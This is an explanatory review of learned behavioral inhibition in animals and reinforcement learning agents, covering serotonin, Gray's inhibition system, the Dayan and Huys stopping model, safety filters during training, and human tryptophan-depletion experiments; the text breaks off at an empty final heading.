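# Learned behavioral inhibition as a safety property of reinforcement learning agents

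## What it means for an agent to hold back

Behavioral inhibition is the stopping, slowing or withholding of an action because the agent predicts harm. An animal shows it when it freezes at a sound that has previously come before a predator. A machine can show it too if its designers give it a way to predict harm and a way to refrain from acting. The inhibition counts as learned when its trigger comes from experience, even if the response itself is innate. Psychologists have studied conflicts between food and shock in rats since at least the 1940s, and neuroscientists have linked the resulting inhibition to the brain chemical serotonin, though with considerable disagreement. Engineers took up the problem because a program that learns by trial and error will try harmful actions as well as useful ones unless something prevents it. Both groups use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

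### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the theory of how an agent can learn to choose the actions that bring it the most reward in the long run. *Opponency Revisited* (Boureau and Dayan, 2010), a review of the brain chemicals serotonin and dopamine, explains it with an animal in a maze. The rooms are the states, and the exits from each room are the actions. Some rooms contain food and others shocks, and the reward is a single number that is positive for food and negative for shocks. A policy is a rule for picking an exit in every room. Picking well is hard because the best exit may not lead straight to food, and everything that comes later matters too. Each room therefore has a value, which is the total future reward, net of punishment, that the animal can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. If the animal knows the correct values, it can simply take the exit to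 the room with the highest one.

Mathematicians call such a maze a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one by its states, its actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward or punishment once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a shock worth −5 counts as −4.5 one step away and about −1.7 ten steps away. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets 1 − γ as the probability, at every step, that the agent drops permanently into a "death" state with no reward. Under either interpretation, an agent with a low γ gives little weight to distant harm as well as distant food.

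An agent with a map of the maze can work out values by simulating routes, which is model-based learning. An agent without a map can learn them from its own surprises, which is model-free learning. The surprise is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected. Lan and Browning (2022), in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about...*, a review of antidepressants, give the usual equations, where V is an estimated value, R the reward on arrival, δ the prediction error and α a learning rate between 0 and 1:

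δ = R + γV(next) − V(current)

V(current) ← V(current) + αδ

Suppose a corridor has an estimated value of +1 and leads, with no reward on the way, to a room that the animal values at −4 because of past shocks. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α = 0.1, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × (−4) − 1 = −4.6, and the corridor's value drops from 1 to 0.54 even though nothing bad happened there. A few more trips would push its value below zero, and from then on the corridor itself would predict harm. Learned inhibition depends on negative value spreading backward in this way, because the agent can then predict harm before it occurs. But a model-free learner has to make the trips to update its values. If someone moves the shock, an agent with an up-to-date map changes course at once, while the model-free learner must encounter the shock in its new place first.

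### Reflex and choice

An agent can use a prediction of harm in two ways. It can take an instrumental action, which it chooses because it has learned what the action does. Or the learned prediction can trigger a Pavlovian response, an innate reaction such as withdrawal that occurs whether or not it benefits the agent.

The standard laboratory demonstration of the Pavlovian kind is conditioned suppression, which *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood* (Dayan and Huys, 2008) describes. An animal learns to press a lever for food and also learns that a light predicts a shock. When the experimenter turns on the light while the animal is working at the lever, the animal presses less. Pressing does not cause the shock and stopping does not prevent it, so pressing less only reduces the animal's food. Dayan and Huys explain that the animal learns the prediction, but its response to the prediction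 evolved rather than being learned and may not suit the situation.

In punishment, pressing the lever causes the shock, and the animal presses less, as it does in conditioned suppression. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. They say punishment suppresses the punished act in particular, while Pavlovian fear suppresses behavior generally. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, tested this distinction in eight mice. Each mouse alternated between two levers every five minutes, and both delivered food. On one lever, every eighth press also brought a brief footshock. The experimenters replayed those shocks with the same timing while the mouse had the other lever, regardless of what it was doing. Over three days, the mice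 cut back on pressing the lever that caused shocks but kept pressing the other one. The sample was small, but each mouse served as its own control and the difference grew from day to day. The result shows that an animal can withhold one harmful action while continuing others. It does not contradict conditioned suppression, since no separate light signaled the replayed shocks.

Selective inhibition of this sort is plainly less wasteful than suppressing all action, but Boureau and Dayan argue that evolution would still keep the blunter kind because learning about danger by trial can be disastrous. An animal that had to discover predators through repeated attacks and escapes would often die before it could use the lesson. Many dangers also come from doing the wrong thing in a bad place, such as venturing into unsafe terrain, and an animal that stops acting altogether avoids these without knowing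 which action was dangerous. When a predator is close, though, staying still can be the wrong response, and the animal needs to fight or run.

Innate responses can also persist when they lead to bad outcomes. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* describes Hershberger's experiment, in which chicks had to run away from visible food to get it and failed to learn to do so. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* cites findings that repeated shocks can make freezing more likely. If animals chose to freeze for its consequences, shocks should make freezing less likely.

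### Gray's system, and serotonin

The psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed that a dedicated brain system makes animals hold back. He based this on what drugs that reduce anxiety, such as barbiturates, benzodiazepines and alcohol, also do to animals' behavior. *Fear, anxiety and their disorders* (McNaughton, 2011) recounts that these drugs impair passive avoidance, which means staying out of harm by not doing something, but animals on them can still escape a shock by moving. Damage to the hippocampus has a very similar effect.

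In *Précis of The neuropsychology of anxiety* (1982), Gray named the underlying mechanism the behavioral inhibition system. It responds to novel stimuli and to stimuli associated with punishment or with the absence of reward. Its output is a package: it halts whatever the animal was doing, and it raises arousal and attention to the surroundings. Gray suggested that the system works as a comparator, checking the events the brain predicted against those that arrive, and that it switches on either when the two disagree or when the predicted event is itself unpleasant. (Personality researchers use the same name for a questionnaire scale, which is a different thing. Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026), in *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, note that the most popular such scale has no items on behavioral inhibition and largely measures worry.)

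Serotonin is a neuromodulator, a chemical that adjusts the activity of many brain regions at once. Most of the forebrain's supply comes from a few clusters of cells in the brainstem, the largest of which is the dorsal raphe nucleus. The evidence linking serotonin to inhibition comes partly from drug experiments. Lan and Browning cite evidence that blocking serotonin transmission releases behavior that punishment had suppressed. Building on this link, Dayan and Huys propose a model in which serotonin cuts short trains of thought that are heading for a bad outcome. A rival proposal, which *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions* summarizes, is that serotonin sets the discount factor and hence the animal's patience.

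The dorsal raphe is too varied to be treated as a simple brake on behavior under either theory. Between one third and two thirds of its neurons do not make serotonin, according to *The role of dorsal raphe nucleus neuropeptides in reward and aversion*. Ohmura and Nagayasu (2025), in *Functional Diversity of Serotonin Neurons in the Dorsal and Median Raphe Nuclei*, review evidence that its serotonin neurons fall into groups with opposing functions, and that activating some of them is rewarding. The median raphe nucleus, a smaller neighbor, is more consistently linked to avoidance and anxiety, though they note that it may look simpler only because fewer people have studied it.

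### A small gamble

The standing example is an action that gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, while not acting gives 0. The expected value of acting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4, so an agent that maximizes average reward keeps acting and receives −5 about one time in ten. This is no mistake given its objective. Anyone who wants it to stop must think either that −5 understates the harm or that something besides the average matters. The margin is not large, however, since the expected value falls to zero if the loss is 9 instead of 5, or if its probability is one in six instead of one in ten.

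An agent that has to learn the odds is worse off. There is a 35% chance that its first ten tries all earn a reward, leaving it with no sign of danger. It could also reach the correct estimate of +0.4 and then take a loss. With a learning rate of 0.1 and nothing further to come after the loss, the estimate drops to −0.14. Not acting now looks better, so an agent that always takes the better-looking option stops and receives no more evidence about the gamble. It has learned to hold back even though acting would earn more reward on average, which is the standard it is meant to follow.

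An agent can hold back in several ways. One is to pause, which delays the action but keeps the option of taking it. In the standing example, if γ is 0.9, a one-step pause that provides no information only reduces the gamble's value from +0.4 to +0.36. If the pause reveals which way the gamble will go, the agent can take the wins and skip the losses, and the value of waiting rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This fits the heightened attention in Gray's account, since an animal gains little from a pause if it learns nothing from it.

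An agent abstains when it takes a default action, often doing nothing, instead of the risky one. In this example, abstaining yields a reward of 0 and is safe only because the default is harmless; doing nothing would be dangerous for a driver on a motorway. An agent defers when it hands the decision to someone else, usually by asking for help. A helper who could foresee the outcome would raise the average reward from 0.4 to 0.9, so asking would be worthwhile if the penalty for it were less than 0.5. If the helper knows no more than the agent, asking adds only the penalty.

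### What sets it off

An agent might hold back because it expects harm, because it is uncertain about the outcome, or because the situation is unfamiliar. People don't separate these reasons in ordinary speech, and Gray's original list of triggers also mixes them. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* describes a theory in which novelty, unexpected events and conflict between options can each activate the same system.

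Expected harm is the size of the bad outcomes weighted by their probability, which is 0.5 in the standing example. Uncertainty is the spread of possible outcomes, measured here by the gamble's standard deviation of 1.8. Either can occur without the other. A lever that always delivers a shock is harmful but involves no uncertainty. An agent that avoided spread alone would needlessly refuse a lever that delivers one or three food pellets at random, since both outcomes are harmless.

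McNaughton makes a similar point against theories that treat anxiety as a response to uncertainty. In Neal Miller's experiments of the 1940s, a hungry rat ran down an alley that had both food and shock at the far end. The tendency to approach was stronger far from the goal, and the tendency to avoid was stronger near it. The rat hesitated where the two were equal. It knew about both the food and the shock, so uncertainty cannot explain its hesitation. Such observations helped to change the theory. In its current form, as Dickison and colleagues present it, the system responds to conflict between approach and avoidance, and since 2020 it has been called the goal inhibition system.

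A situation is unfamiliar when an agent has little experience on which to base its value estimates. This differs from uncertainty about the outcome. A gambler who has played one slot machine ten thousand times is familiar with the situation but still cannot predict the next result. An agent in a room unlike any it has learned from is out-of-distribution, but its learned value function will usually return an estimate anyway. That estimate may be +0.4, with no sign that it is a guess. If the true chance of loss in the new room is one in five, the action is worth −0.2. An agent that holds back only when it predicts harm will enter the room, because it has not yet learned to associate anything there with harm.

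### Inhibition as a safety property

To count as a safety property of a learning agent, inhibition should reduce harm during and after learning and keep irreversible errors rare, with the lost reward stated. The definition includes lost reward because an agent that never acts trivially meets the other conditions, at least where doing nothing is harmless. Over a hundred rounds of the standing example, an agent that always acts collects 40 units of reward on average and suffers ten losses, while one that always abstains collects nothing and suffers none. The abstaining agent therefore gives up 4 units of reward for each loss it avoids. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the losses are.

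Harm during training and harm after training need to be measured separately. A reflex that keeps an agent out of bad states throughout training may also keep it from learning accurately how bad those states are. The agent then performs well only while the reflex lasts.

Maximizing average reward handles irreversible errors badly, meaning mistakes that no later good performance can make up for. If the first loss in the standing example also ends the game, an agent that keeps playing has only a 12% chance of lasting twenty rounds. But it wins nine times on average before it loses, for an average total of 9 − 5 = +4, compared with 0 for staying out, so an agent that maximizes average reward plays until it is destroyed. It has a reason to stop only if the reward function gives its continued existence some value beyond the winnings from this gamble.

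A designer could avoid much of this with a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden actions or a speed limit. The rule works from the first day, and nobody has to be harmed for the agent to acquire it. But it covers only the dangers its author thought of, and it stays in force after those dangers have gone. An agent that learns inhibition can come to avoid dangers nobody listed, but it usually has to encounter some harm first, and what it learns may not carry over to other settings. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe rats that learned to press a lever in one chamber and then received shocks for pressing it in a second. The rats stopped pressing, but they started again when they were returned to the first chamber or placed in a third they had never seen.

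## The Dayan and Huys model of stopping actions that lead to harm

In 2008 Dayan and Huys built a small mathematical model to resolve a contradiction in the evidence on serotonin. Serotonin seems to help animals predict punishment, so a person with less of it should expect less punishment and feel better. But lowering serotonin in people who have recovered from depression can bring their symptoms back, and the usual first treatment for depression is a drug that slows the brain's reabsorption of serotonin. Dayan and Huys base their explanation on another proposed role of serotonin, inhibiting trains of thought. An agent that learns with this inhibition in place comes to rely on it and ends up too optimistic about the states the inhibition kept it from visiting. The same could happen to any agent that learns from experience while something else keeps it away from harm.

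### The states and the stopping rule

The agent in the model moves from one thought to the next until it reaches an outcome. Dayan and Huys treat each thought as an action, and they intend the scheme to cover outward actions too. The model has 800 internal states, which carry no reward themselves. Half are good, meaning they mostly lead to good outcomes, and half are bad. Of the 200 outcomes, half are good and half are bad. Their rewards come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, with positive values for good outcomes and negative values for bad ones. Good outcomes therefore average about +0.8 and bad ones about −0.8.

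Every internal state has eight links. From a good state, three lead to other good states, three to good outcomes, one to a bad state and one to a bad outcome. A bad state is the mirror image. In the basic version the agent has no say in which link it takes and follows one at random. Half the links end the train, so a train passes through two internal states on average, and over many trains the good and bad endings roughly cancel out. The average value V of a good state follows from its links and the discount factor, γ = 0.9:

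V = 0.9 × (3/8 × V + 3/8 × 0.8 − 1/8 × V − 1/8 × 0.8)

This gives V ≈ 0.23. By symmetry, the average bad state is worth −0.23.

The brake acts on these values. Whenever the agent is in an internal state, it carries on with a probability that depends on the state's estimated value and on α, the strength of serotonin:

P(continue) = 1 if V ≥ 0

P(continue) = exp(αV) if V < 0

Dayan and Huys set α to 20 for normal serotonin. At that setting, the agent continues 82% of the time from a state worth −0.01, 13.5% of the time from a state worth −0.1, and 1% of the time from a state worth −0.23. Inhibition never stops it in a state with a positive value, however small. After inhibition stops the agent, it starts again from a randomly chosen internal state and receives no penalty, so stopping is less of a disadvantage than it would be for most real agents.

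The agent starts with a value estimate of zero for every internal state and learns over 20,000 trains, using the prediction-error rule from the previous section with a learning rate of 0.05. The brake uses the current estimates, so they determine where the agent stops and therefore what it can learn next.

### Safer learning, poorer knowledge

Without the brake (α = 0), 20,000 trains were enough for the estimates to match the true values apart from random noise. With α = 20, the agent earned more reward while it was learning because fewer trains reached a bad outcome. If the brake blocked every bad state completely, only trains passing through good states would finish. Good outcomes outnumber bad ones three to one from a good state, so the average reward per finished train would be roughly 0.4 instead of zero. The remaining bad outcomes would come from the single link that leads directly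 from a good state to a bad outcome. The brake cannot prevent these because the state before them has a positive value.

With inhibition, estimates for good states stayed fairly close to the true values, but estimates for bad states were much too high, and the error grew with α. This happens because inhibition slows learning about a state as soon as the agent starts to learn that the state is bad. In a bad state worth −0.23, the first visit lowers the estimate by about 0.012 on average. Once the estimate reaches −0.1, the agent continues on only 13.5% of its visits, and the average change per visit is less than a tenth of what it was on the first. An agent without inhibition visits each state about fifty times in 20,000 trains, which moves the estimate 92% of the way from zero to the true value. With inhibition, fifty visits would move the estimate to about −0.11, less than half of the way.

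The error in the agent's estimates also depends on how it learns from stops, and Dayan and Huys consider two versions. In the one they mostly report, the agent leaves its estimate unchanged when a train of thought is stopped, so it learns about bad states slowly but without distortion. In the other, each stop moves the estimate toward zero, as though the agent had passed through the state unharmed. For a state with a true value of −0.23, the estimate then settles at about −0.06, where the effect of the stops balances that of the bad outcomes, and further experience would not lower it. This estimate is correct in one sense, as the state's value to an agent whose inhibition usually works, but it badly understates the danger of the state.

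Dayan and Huys acknowledge that the optimism also comes from the initial estimates. Starting them at zero treats unknown states as harmless. If every estimate started at −0.23 instead, the agent would continue through an unfamiliar state about once in a hundred visits, and it would take a very long time to learn that half of these states were good. Inhibition preserves the agent's initial estimates of the states it avoids, whether they were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

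The optimism also spreads backward to earlier states, through the same process that lets an agent predict harm early. In a supplementary version of the model, the agent passes through four levels of internal states before it reaches an outcome. With inhibition on, its value estimates were too high at every level, for both good and bad states, but more so for bad ones.

Dayan and Huys derive a prediction from their model that nobody had tested when they wrote. People who learn a task of this kind while their serotonin is low should learn its dangers properly and therefore explore less once their serotonin returns to normal. People who learn it on a drug that raises serotonin should explore more afterward.

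### Taking the brake away

To simulate a drop in serotonin, Dayan and Huys let the agent learn with α = 20, froze its estimates, and then lowered α. Average reward fell steeply. At α = 0 it was slightly below zero, but only because the sampled outcomes were slightly unbalanced. The share of time spent in good states fell only from 55% to 50%, because a stopped train of thought restarts at random, half the time in another bad state. The main benefit of inhibition had therefore been to keep trains of thought from ending in bad outcomes.

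In the basic model, reward falls when inhibition is removed because all of the agent's good results had come from inhibition, its only way of avoiding anything. The fall does not show that the agent's false optimism lowers its reward. With α at zero, the agent follows links at random regardless of its estimates, so it would earn the same even if it knew every value perfectly.

False optimism does harm when inhibition is weak but still working, because it makes the agent less likely to stop in bad states. At α = 5, an agent that correctly values a bad state at −0.23 stops there 68% of the time. An agent that was sheltered by inhibition while learning values the same state at −0.11 and stops only 42% of the time.

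Removing the brake also makes bad outcomes more surprising, which Dayan and Huys link to depression. They cite evidence that people suffer less from a bad outcome they expected than from one that is worse than expected. In the model, prediction errors on reaching bad outcomes became much larger once the brake was off, while those for good outcomes hardly changed. Much of that increase comes from the errors happening more often, since the reported figures weight each error by its probability. The agent's false value estimates also make individual errors larger. Going from a bad state to an outcome of −0.8 gives a prediction error of −0.61 if the agent values the state at −0.11, compared with −0.49 if it has the correct value. Dayan and Huys concede that the model is an incomplete account of depression. Only about half of formerly depressed patients relapse when their serotonin is lowered,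 drugs that block dopamine can also bring symptoms back, and the model may fit anxiety better than depression.

### Artificial agents that learn behind a brake

Engineers have run the same experiment on artificial agents that do choose their own actions. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation, many of them under a monitor that takes over when the agent's next action would lead to an unsafe state. One task was to steer a spacecraft in two dimensions to within 20 meters of another, arriving at less than 0.2 meters per second. One group of agents trained with the monitor and received no penalty when it intervened. These agents succeeded 92% of the time with the monitor on and 34% of the time with it off.

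Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the monitor, and that chance plays a large part, since agents with identical settings differed depending on the random seed used in training. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, agents with the same type of monitor did perfectly whether it was on or off. Dependence was less likely when the agent received a small penalty for each intervention, presumably because the agent could then learn that its own choice had been a bad one. In the two-dimensional docking task, the penalty raised success without the monitor to 46% but lowered success with the monitor to 73%. The agents that were most consistently among the best without a monitor had also trained without one, and had received a penalty each time they broke a safety limit. They had to break the limits to learn about the danger, which is often acceptable only in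 a simulator.

A designer can therefore make a stop teach the agent something. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, a study of learning controllers for small drones, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) reduce the agent's reward in proportion to the square of the brake's correction, so a more dangerous proposal brings a larger penalty. In the terms of the 2008 model, this adds a third possibility to a stop that teaches nothing and a stop that makes the state look safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) builds the interventions into the agent's training task. It guarantees safety during and after training, but only if the intervention rule meets certain conditions and the agent ends up with a nearly optimal policy for the altered task.

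The other response is to keep the brake permanently. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept that an agent may come to depend on the brake, but point out that this causes no trouble if the brake is always there. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that trains with a perfect brake, and keeps it afterward, can in the long run earn as much reward as the best policy that never causes harm. The proof assumes that the brake overrides an action only when the action would take the agent out of the region where it can still be kept safe.

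The result does not contradict the 2008 model, because the two brakes use different sources of knowledge. The brake that Oh and colleagues describe is finished before the agent starts its task, so the agent's ignorance cannot weaken it. In the Dayan and Huys model, the brake relies on the agent's own estimates, which it also distorts. A separate source of knowledge about harm looks like the better choice for a designer, provided that someone can build one that never fails. If it does fail, the proof does not cover how the agent will behave.

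An agent that has accurately learned which states are dangerous may later forget. The 2008 model stores each state's value separately, so the value stays the same until the agent visits that state again. A neural network doesn't store values separately, and training it on new experience can overwrite what it learned from old experience. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) reports agents that learned to avoid catastrophic states, forgot about them once their policy had changed, and went back. One current remedy is to keep old experience and continue training on it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) describes a system for humanoid robots in which a separate network estimates harm and keeps learning from a large store of earlier experience, including unsafe and nearly unsafe moments that the robot's present policy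 no longer produces.

### Net value or any prediction of harm

The gamble in the running example has a value of +0.4, so an agent that has learned this value correctly will never hold back, however strong its serotonin signal is. In this form, the stopping rule corrects an agent that would otherwise act without regard to value, but it adds no caution to an agent that already maximizes average reward.

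An agent can recover from mistaken caution more easily under the exponential rule than under a strict one, because it still sometimes accepts the gamble and can learn that stopping was a mistake. After the unlucky loss that lowers the estimate to −0.14, an agent with α = 20 would still accept the gamble 6% of the time instead of quitting for good. One win would raise the estimate to about −0.03 and the chance of accepting again to roughly 60%.

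Dayan and Huys also raise an alternative, in which any prediction of harm might stop an animal even when the expected reward is larger. This could happen if the brain predicts reward and punishment with two separate systems, as theories that set dopamine against serotonin suppose, because the animal could then expect both at once. In the running example, the separate harm estimate is −0.5, and the same formula gives exp(−10), so about one attempt in 22,000 goes ahead. The harm rule therefore almost always stops a gamble that the net-value rule, with the same odds and formula, never stops.

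Some of this gap comes from the choice of α. With α = 1.4 instead of 20, the harm rule would let about half of the attempts through. But no value of α is neutral, and lowering it also weakens the inhibition of purely harmful states. The agent enters a purely harmful state worth −0.1 13.5% of the time at α = 20, but would enter it 87% of the time at α = 1.4.

Whether expected net value or expected harm should stop an action depends on what the negative numbers represent. If −5 is a true measure of the loss, and the agent can absorb it and play again, the net rule is right and the harm rule forgoes an expected 0.4 a round. If the loss is irreversible, or if whoever chose the figure of −5 was guessing, there is a good case for the harm rule, because a large reward can no longer outweigh the danger. Gray's later theory suggests a compromise in which conflict between approach and avoidance triggers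 the stop. The gamble, with 0.9 of expected gain against 0.5 of expected harm, would count as a conflict, and the agent would stop and investigate rather than give up. Dayan and Huys note that their own model includes the interruption but not the investigation that should follow it. *A Competition of Critics in Human Decision-Making* presents a later model in which an optimist that promotes a decision competes over time with a pessimist that inhibits it, so a prediction of harm can delay or weaken a choice without vetoing it.

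### Rewards behind punishments

Stopping at a state with a bad value makes sense only if what lies beyond is no better. Dayan and Huys altered the four-level version of the model so that this was false. Every good outcome was now worth +1 and every bad one −1, but each state on the way to a good outcome gave a reward of −0.4, and each state on the way to a bad outcome gave +0.4. The true values at the first three levels changed sign. Inhibition therefore stops trains of thought leading to good outcomes and lets through those leading to bad ones.

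By the agent's own rewards, this is not obviously a mistake, because four losses of 0.4 outweigh the final +1 and four gains of 0.4 outweigh the final −1. It looks much worse if the −1 stands for something irreversible, because the brake then steers the agent through pleasant steps toward disaster and only begins to act at the last level. A brake that responded to any predicted harm would act earlier on that path, but it would also act on the unpleasant path that leads to +1. Neither rule distinguishes a loss worth accepting from a sign of worse to come. People seem to have a similar difficulty. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that volunteers stopped thinking a plan through when they met a large loss, even when this made them miss a larger gain behind it.

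The brake can also reduce reward when the agent can choose its links. In another variation, Dayan and Huys gave the agent a preference for steps that lead to states with good values. When the preference was very strong, the agent earned more with the brake off. Every bad state has at least one link back to the good half of the model, and an agent that chooses well would take it if the brake did not stop it first. The average bad state also has one link to a good outcome, worth about 0.72 after a step of discounting. The brake stops the agent in that state 99% of the time because it responds to the state's average value, which assumes that the agent picks links at random. A crude brake is therefore most useful to an agent that chooses badly, and the same setting can reduce the agent's reward as its choices improve.

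The benefit of stopping also depends on where the agent restarts. When Dayan and Huys made trains of thought begin more often in bad states, to imitate depressed people's tendency to recall bad memories, average reward dropped sharply. At the most extreme setting, with inhibition turned off, the agent spent only 27% of its time in good states. The model also has no equivalent of running away, which takes energy that Dayan and Huys suspect dopamine supplies.

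Dayan and Huys leave open how strong the inhibition should be. The answer depends on weighing the harm an agent suffers while learning what a state is worth against the benefit of knowing it. They point to existing mathematical tools for this trade-off but don't apply them. In their simulations they set α themselves, but they suggest that an animal might adjust it based on the rewards and punishments it has met. Low serotonin could then sometimes be a response to experience instead of a fault in the cells.

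## Experiments on serotonin, punishment and withheld action

In the 2008 model, more serotonin should make an animal less likely to continue an action when it predicts something bad. A drop in lever pressing when serotonin rises would fit this prediction, but could also have other explanations. Serotonin might signal punishment, so that raising it makes the animal expect more harm. It might suppress action directly, perhaps even when the animal expects no harm. Or it might weaken reward learning, so that the animal presses less because it has come to expect less food. Few experiments separate these possibilities, and the results of those that do often conflict.

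### Dopamine and serotonin as opponents

The most exact version of the claim that serotonin signals punishment grew out of a theory of dopamine. Short bursts of activity in dopamine cells appear to report the prediction error for reward. But a cell cannot fire at a negative rate, and dopamine cells fire so slowly at rest that a pause conveys little. Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, therefore proposed that serotonin carries much of the negative part, which makes the full prediction error a difference:

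δ = dopamine signal − serotonin signal

Dopamine and serotonin each have a fast and a slow component. Fast dopamine signals surprising rewards, while slow serotonin tracks the animal's average recent reward, the baseline for judging a new one. More tentatively, Daw and colleagues suggest that the roles are reversed for punishment, with fast serotonin signaling surprising punishments and slow dopamine tracking the average punishment.

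An agent that plays the standing gamble round after round receives an average of 0.9 in reward and 0.5 in punishment per round. After a win, dopamine is at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and serotonin at 0.9, so the prediction error is +0.6. After a loss, dopamine is at 0.5 and serotonin at 5 + 0.9 = 5.9, so the error is −5.4. A single signal that compared each outcome with the average of +0.4 would give the same errors. If the game suddenly stops, the slow signals still produce an error of −0.4 until they fade, so the agent registers a disappointment although nothing bad has happened. Psychologists had long known that the end of a long run of rewards is unpleasant, and this was one of the facts the theory was meant to explain.

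The evidence in 2002 was mostly indirect. Drugs that boost serotonin oppose feeding and other behavior that dopamine promotes, and removing serotonin has effects much like those of amphetamine. But Daw and colleagues concede that recordings from serotonin cells had shown little beyond a link with general motor arousal, and that there was much less evidence of dopamine inhibiting serotonin than of serotonin inhibiting dopamine. Theorists also disagree about what the slow serotonin signal tracks. Lan and Browning describe a later proposal in which it tracks average punishment instead of average reward, so that animals act less vigorously where actions tend to turn out badly.

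Dayan himself later gave up the 2002 account. Boureau and Dayan call it untenable, partly because it leaves out Pavlovian responses and partly because newer experiments had separated valence (punishment to reward) from action (inhibition to vigor), which the account had treated as one. Punishment usually goes with inhibition and reward with vigor, but an experimenter can reward people for keeping still or punish them for failing to move. If serotonin signals punishment, changing it should affect behavior wherever there is punishment, including when people have to act to avoid it. If serotonin inhibits action, changing it should affect stillness even when stillness earns a reward. The 2008 model predicts an effect mainly where people hold back because they expect something bad.

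### Lowering serotonin with a drink

The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. Researchers can lower serotonin in volunteers for a few hours by giving them a drink that contains other amino acids but no tryptophan. Faulkner and Deakin's *The role of serotonin in reward, punishment and behavioural inhibition in humans* reviews 36 experiments that used this method, called acute tryptophan depletion.

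Crockett, Clark and Robbins designed a task in 2009 to separate punishment from withheld action, and Gaber, Dingerkus and colleagues (2015) used it again in *Studying the effects of dietary body weight-adjusted acute tryptophan depletion*. Volunteers see a checkerboard of 25 squares in two colors. They must press a button if most of the squares are the target color and hold back if not. The payoffs change from block to block. In one block, a correct press earns 10 points and correctly holding back earns 1. In another, a wrong press loses 10 points and wrongly holding back loses 1. Two more blocks swap these values between pressing and holding back.

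In the 2009 experiment, people given the placebo drink responded more slowly in punished blocks than in rewarded ones. Tryptophan depletion abolished this slowing, and the effect was larger in people whose tryptophan had fallen further. Depletion did not make people worse at withholding presses in general. They also still shifted their choices away from the more heavily punished mistake, so they knew what the punishments were. These results are close to what the 2008 model requires. They do not fit the idea that serotonin signals punishment in general, or that it inhibits action in general.

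Gaber and colleagues, including Crockett, could not reproduce the result in 24 adults who each did the task after depletion and after a control drink. Punishment did not slow these volunteers even after the control drink, possibly because their pay did not depend on their score, so depletion had no slowing to remove. They were faster overall after depletion (503 milliseconds against 559) and slightly more accurate, but practice may explain this, because 15 of the 24 had the depletion drink on their second visit. The control drink raised the ratio of tryptophan to competing amino acids by 67%, while depletion lowered it by 84%, so the experiment compared low serotonin production with what was probably higher production than usual.

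Den Ouden, Swart and colleagues (2015), in *Acute serotonin depletion releases motivated inhibition of response vigour*, found that lowering serotonin makes people respond more vigorously only if something was motivating them to hold back, which would explain the failure. The effect was the same whether the motive was reward or punishment. This favors a brake on action that does not depend on predicted harm, and it conflicts with the 2009 result.

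Other depletion experiments test the Pavlovian part of the theory more directly. In a Pavlovian–instrumental transfer task, people learn to make a response and separately learn that a picture or sound predicts a loss. The experimenter then presents that cue while they are responding, much as the light comes on in conditioned suppression. *Depression is associated with enhanced aversive Pavlovian control over instrumental behaviour* compares two depletion studies. In one, lower serotonin reduced both Pavlovian and instrumental responses to aversive events. In the other, it strengthened the influence of aversive cues but did not change the influence of rewarding cues.

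Fear-conditioning studies are similarly split. *The Influence of Serotonin on Fear Learning* reports that depletion weakened prediction-error signals in the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex, along with the body's automatic reactions to the threatening cue. In *Serotonin depletion impairs both Pavlovian and instrumental reversal learning in healthy humans*, Kanen, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues (2021) found instead that depleted volunteers reacted more strongly to a cue for an electric shock in the first stage of learning. When the cues swapped roles, however, these volunteers were worse at updating their reactions, and depleted volunteers in a second experiment were worse at updating their choices. The two experiments had 97 participants in total, many more than most in this field. A shortage of serotonin may therefore impair learning about changes in danger more than it impairs learning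 about the danger initially.

An older theory could help explain some of these contradictions. According to Faulkner and Deakin, Deakin and Graeff proposed that serotonin supports avoidance that an animal has learned in advance and suppresses the panic and flight that a present threat triggers. If they are right, less serotonin could weaken learned avoidance but strengthen panic and flight, so the result would depend on which response the task measured.

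### Cutting a plan short

These tasks involve button presses, whereas the 2008 model is about trains of thought. The closest test of the model's account of thinking is a 2012 experiment by Huys and colleagues. Volunteers learned a small network of states in which every move brought a known gain or loss, and then had to plan several moves ahead. Huys and colleagues used the volunteers' choices to estimate how likely they were to keep thinking past each kind of outcome. They found that volunteers cut their planning short at large losses, even when this cost them money.

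A route with a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth +70. Someone who thinks past the loss only half the time values the route at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0 on average, so a safe alternative worth 20 looks better. A general tendency to overweight losses did not explain this failure to think past a loss, called pruning, so pruning looks more like a reflex operating within a deliberate calculation.

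The experiment did not manipulate or measure serotonin, so its link to serotonin is indirect, through mood. People with more symptoms of low mood, though not enough for a diagnosis, pruned more. This seems to contradict the 2008 model, which attributes depression to weakened inhibition. The model and the finding could both be right if people prone to depression rely more on pruning and are therefore more affected when it fails, but the experiment did not follow anyone for long enough to test this.

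### Raising serotonin directly

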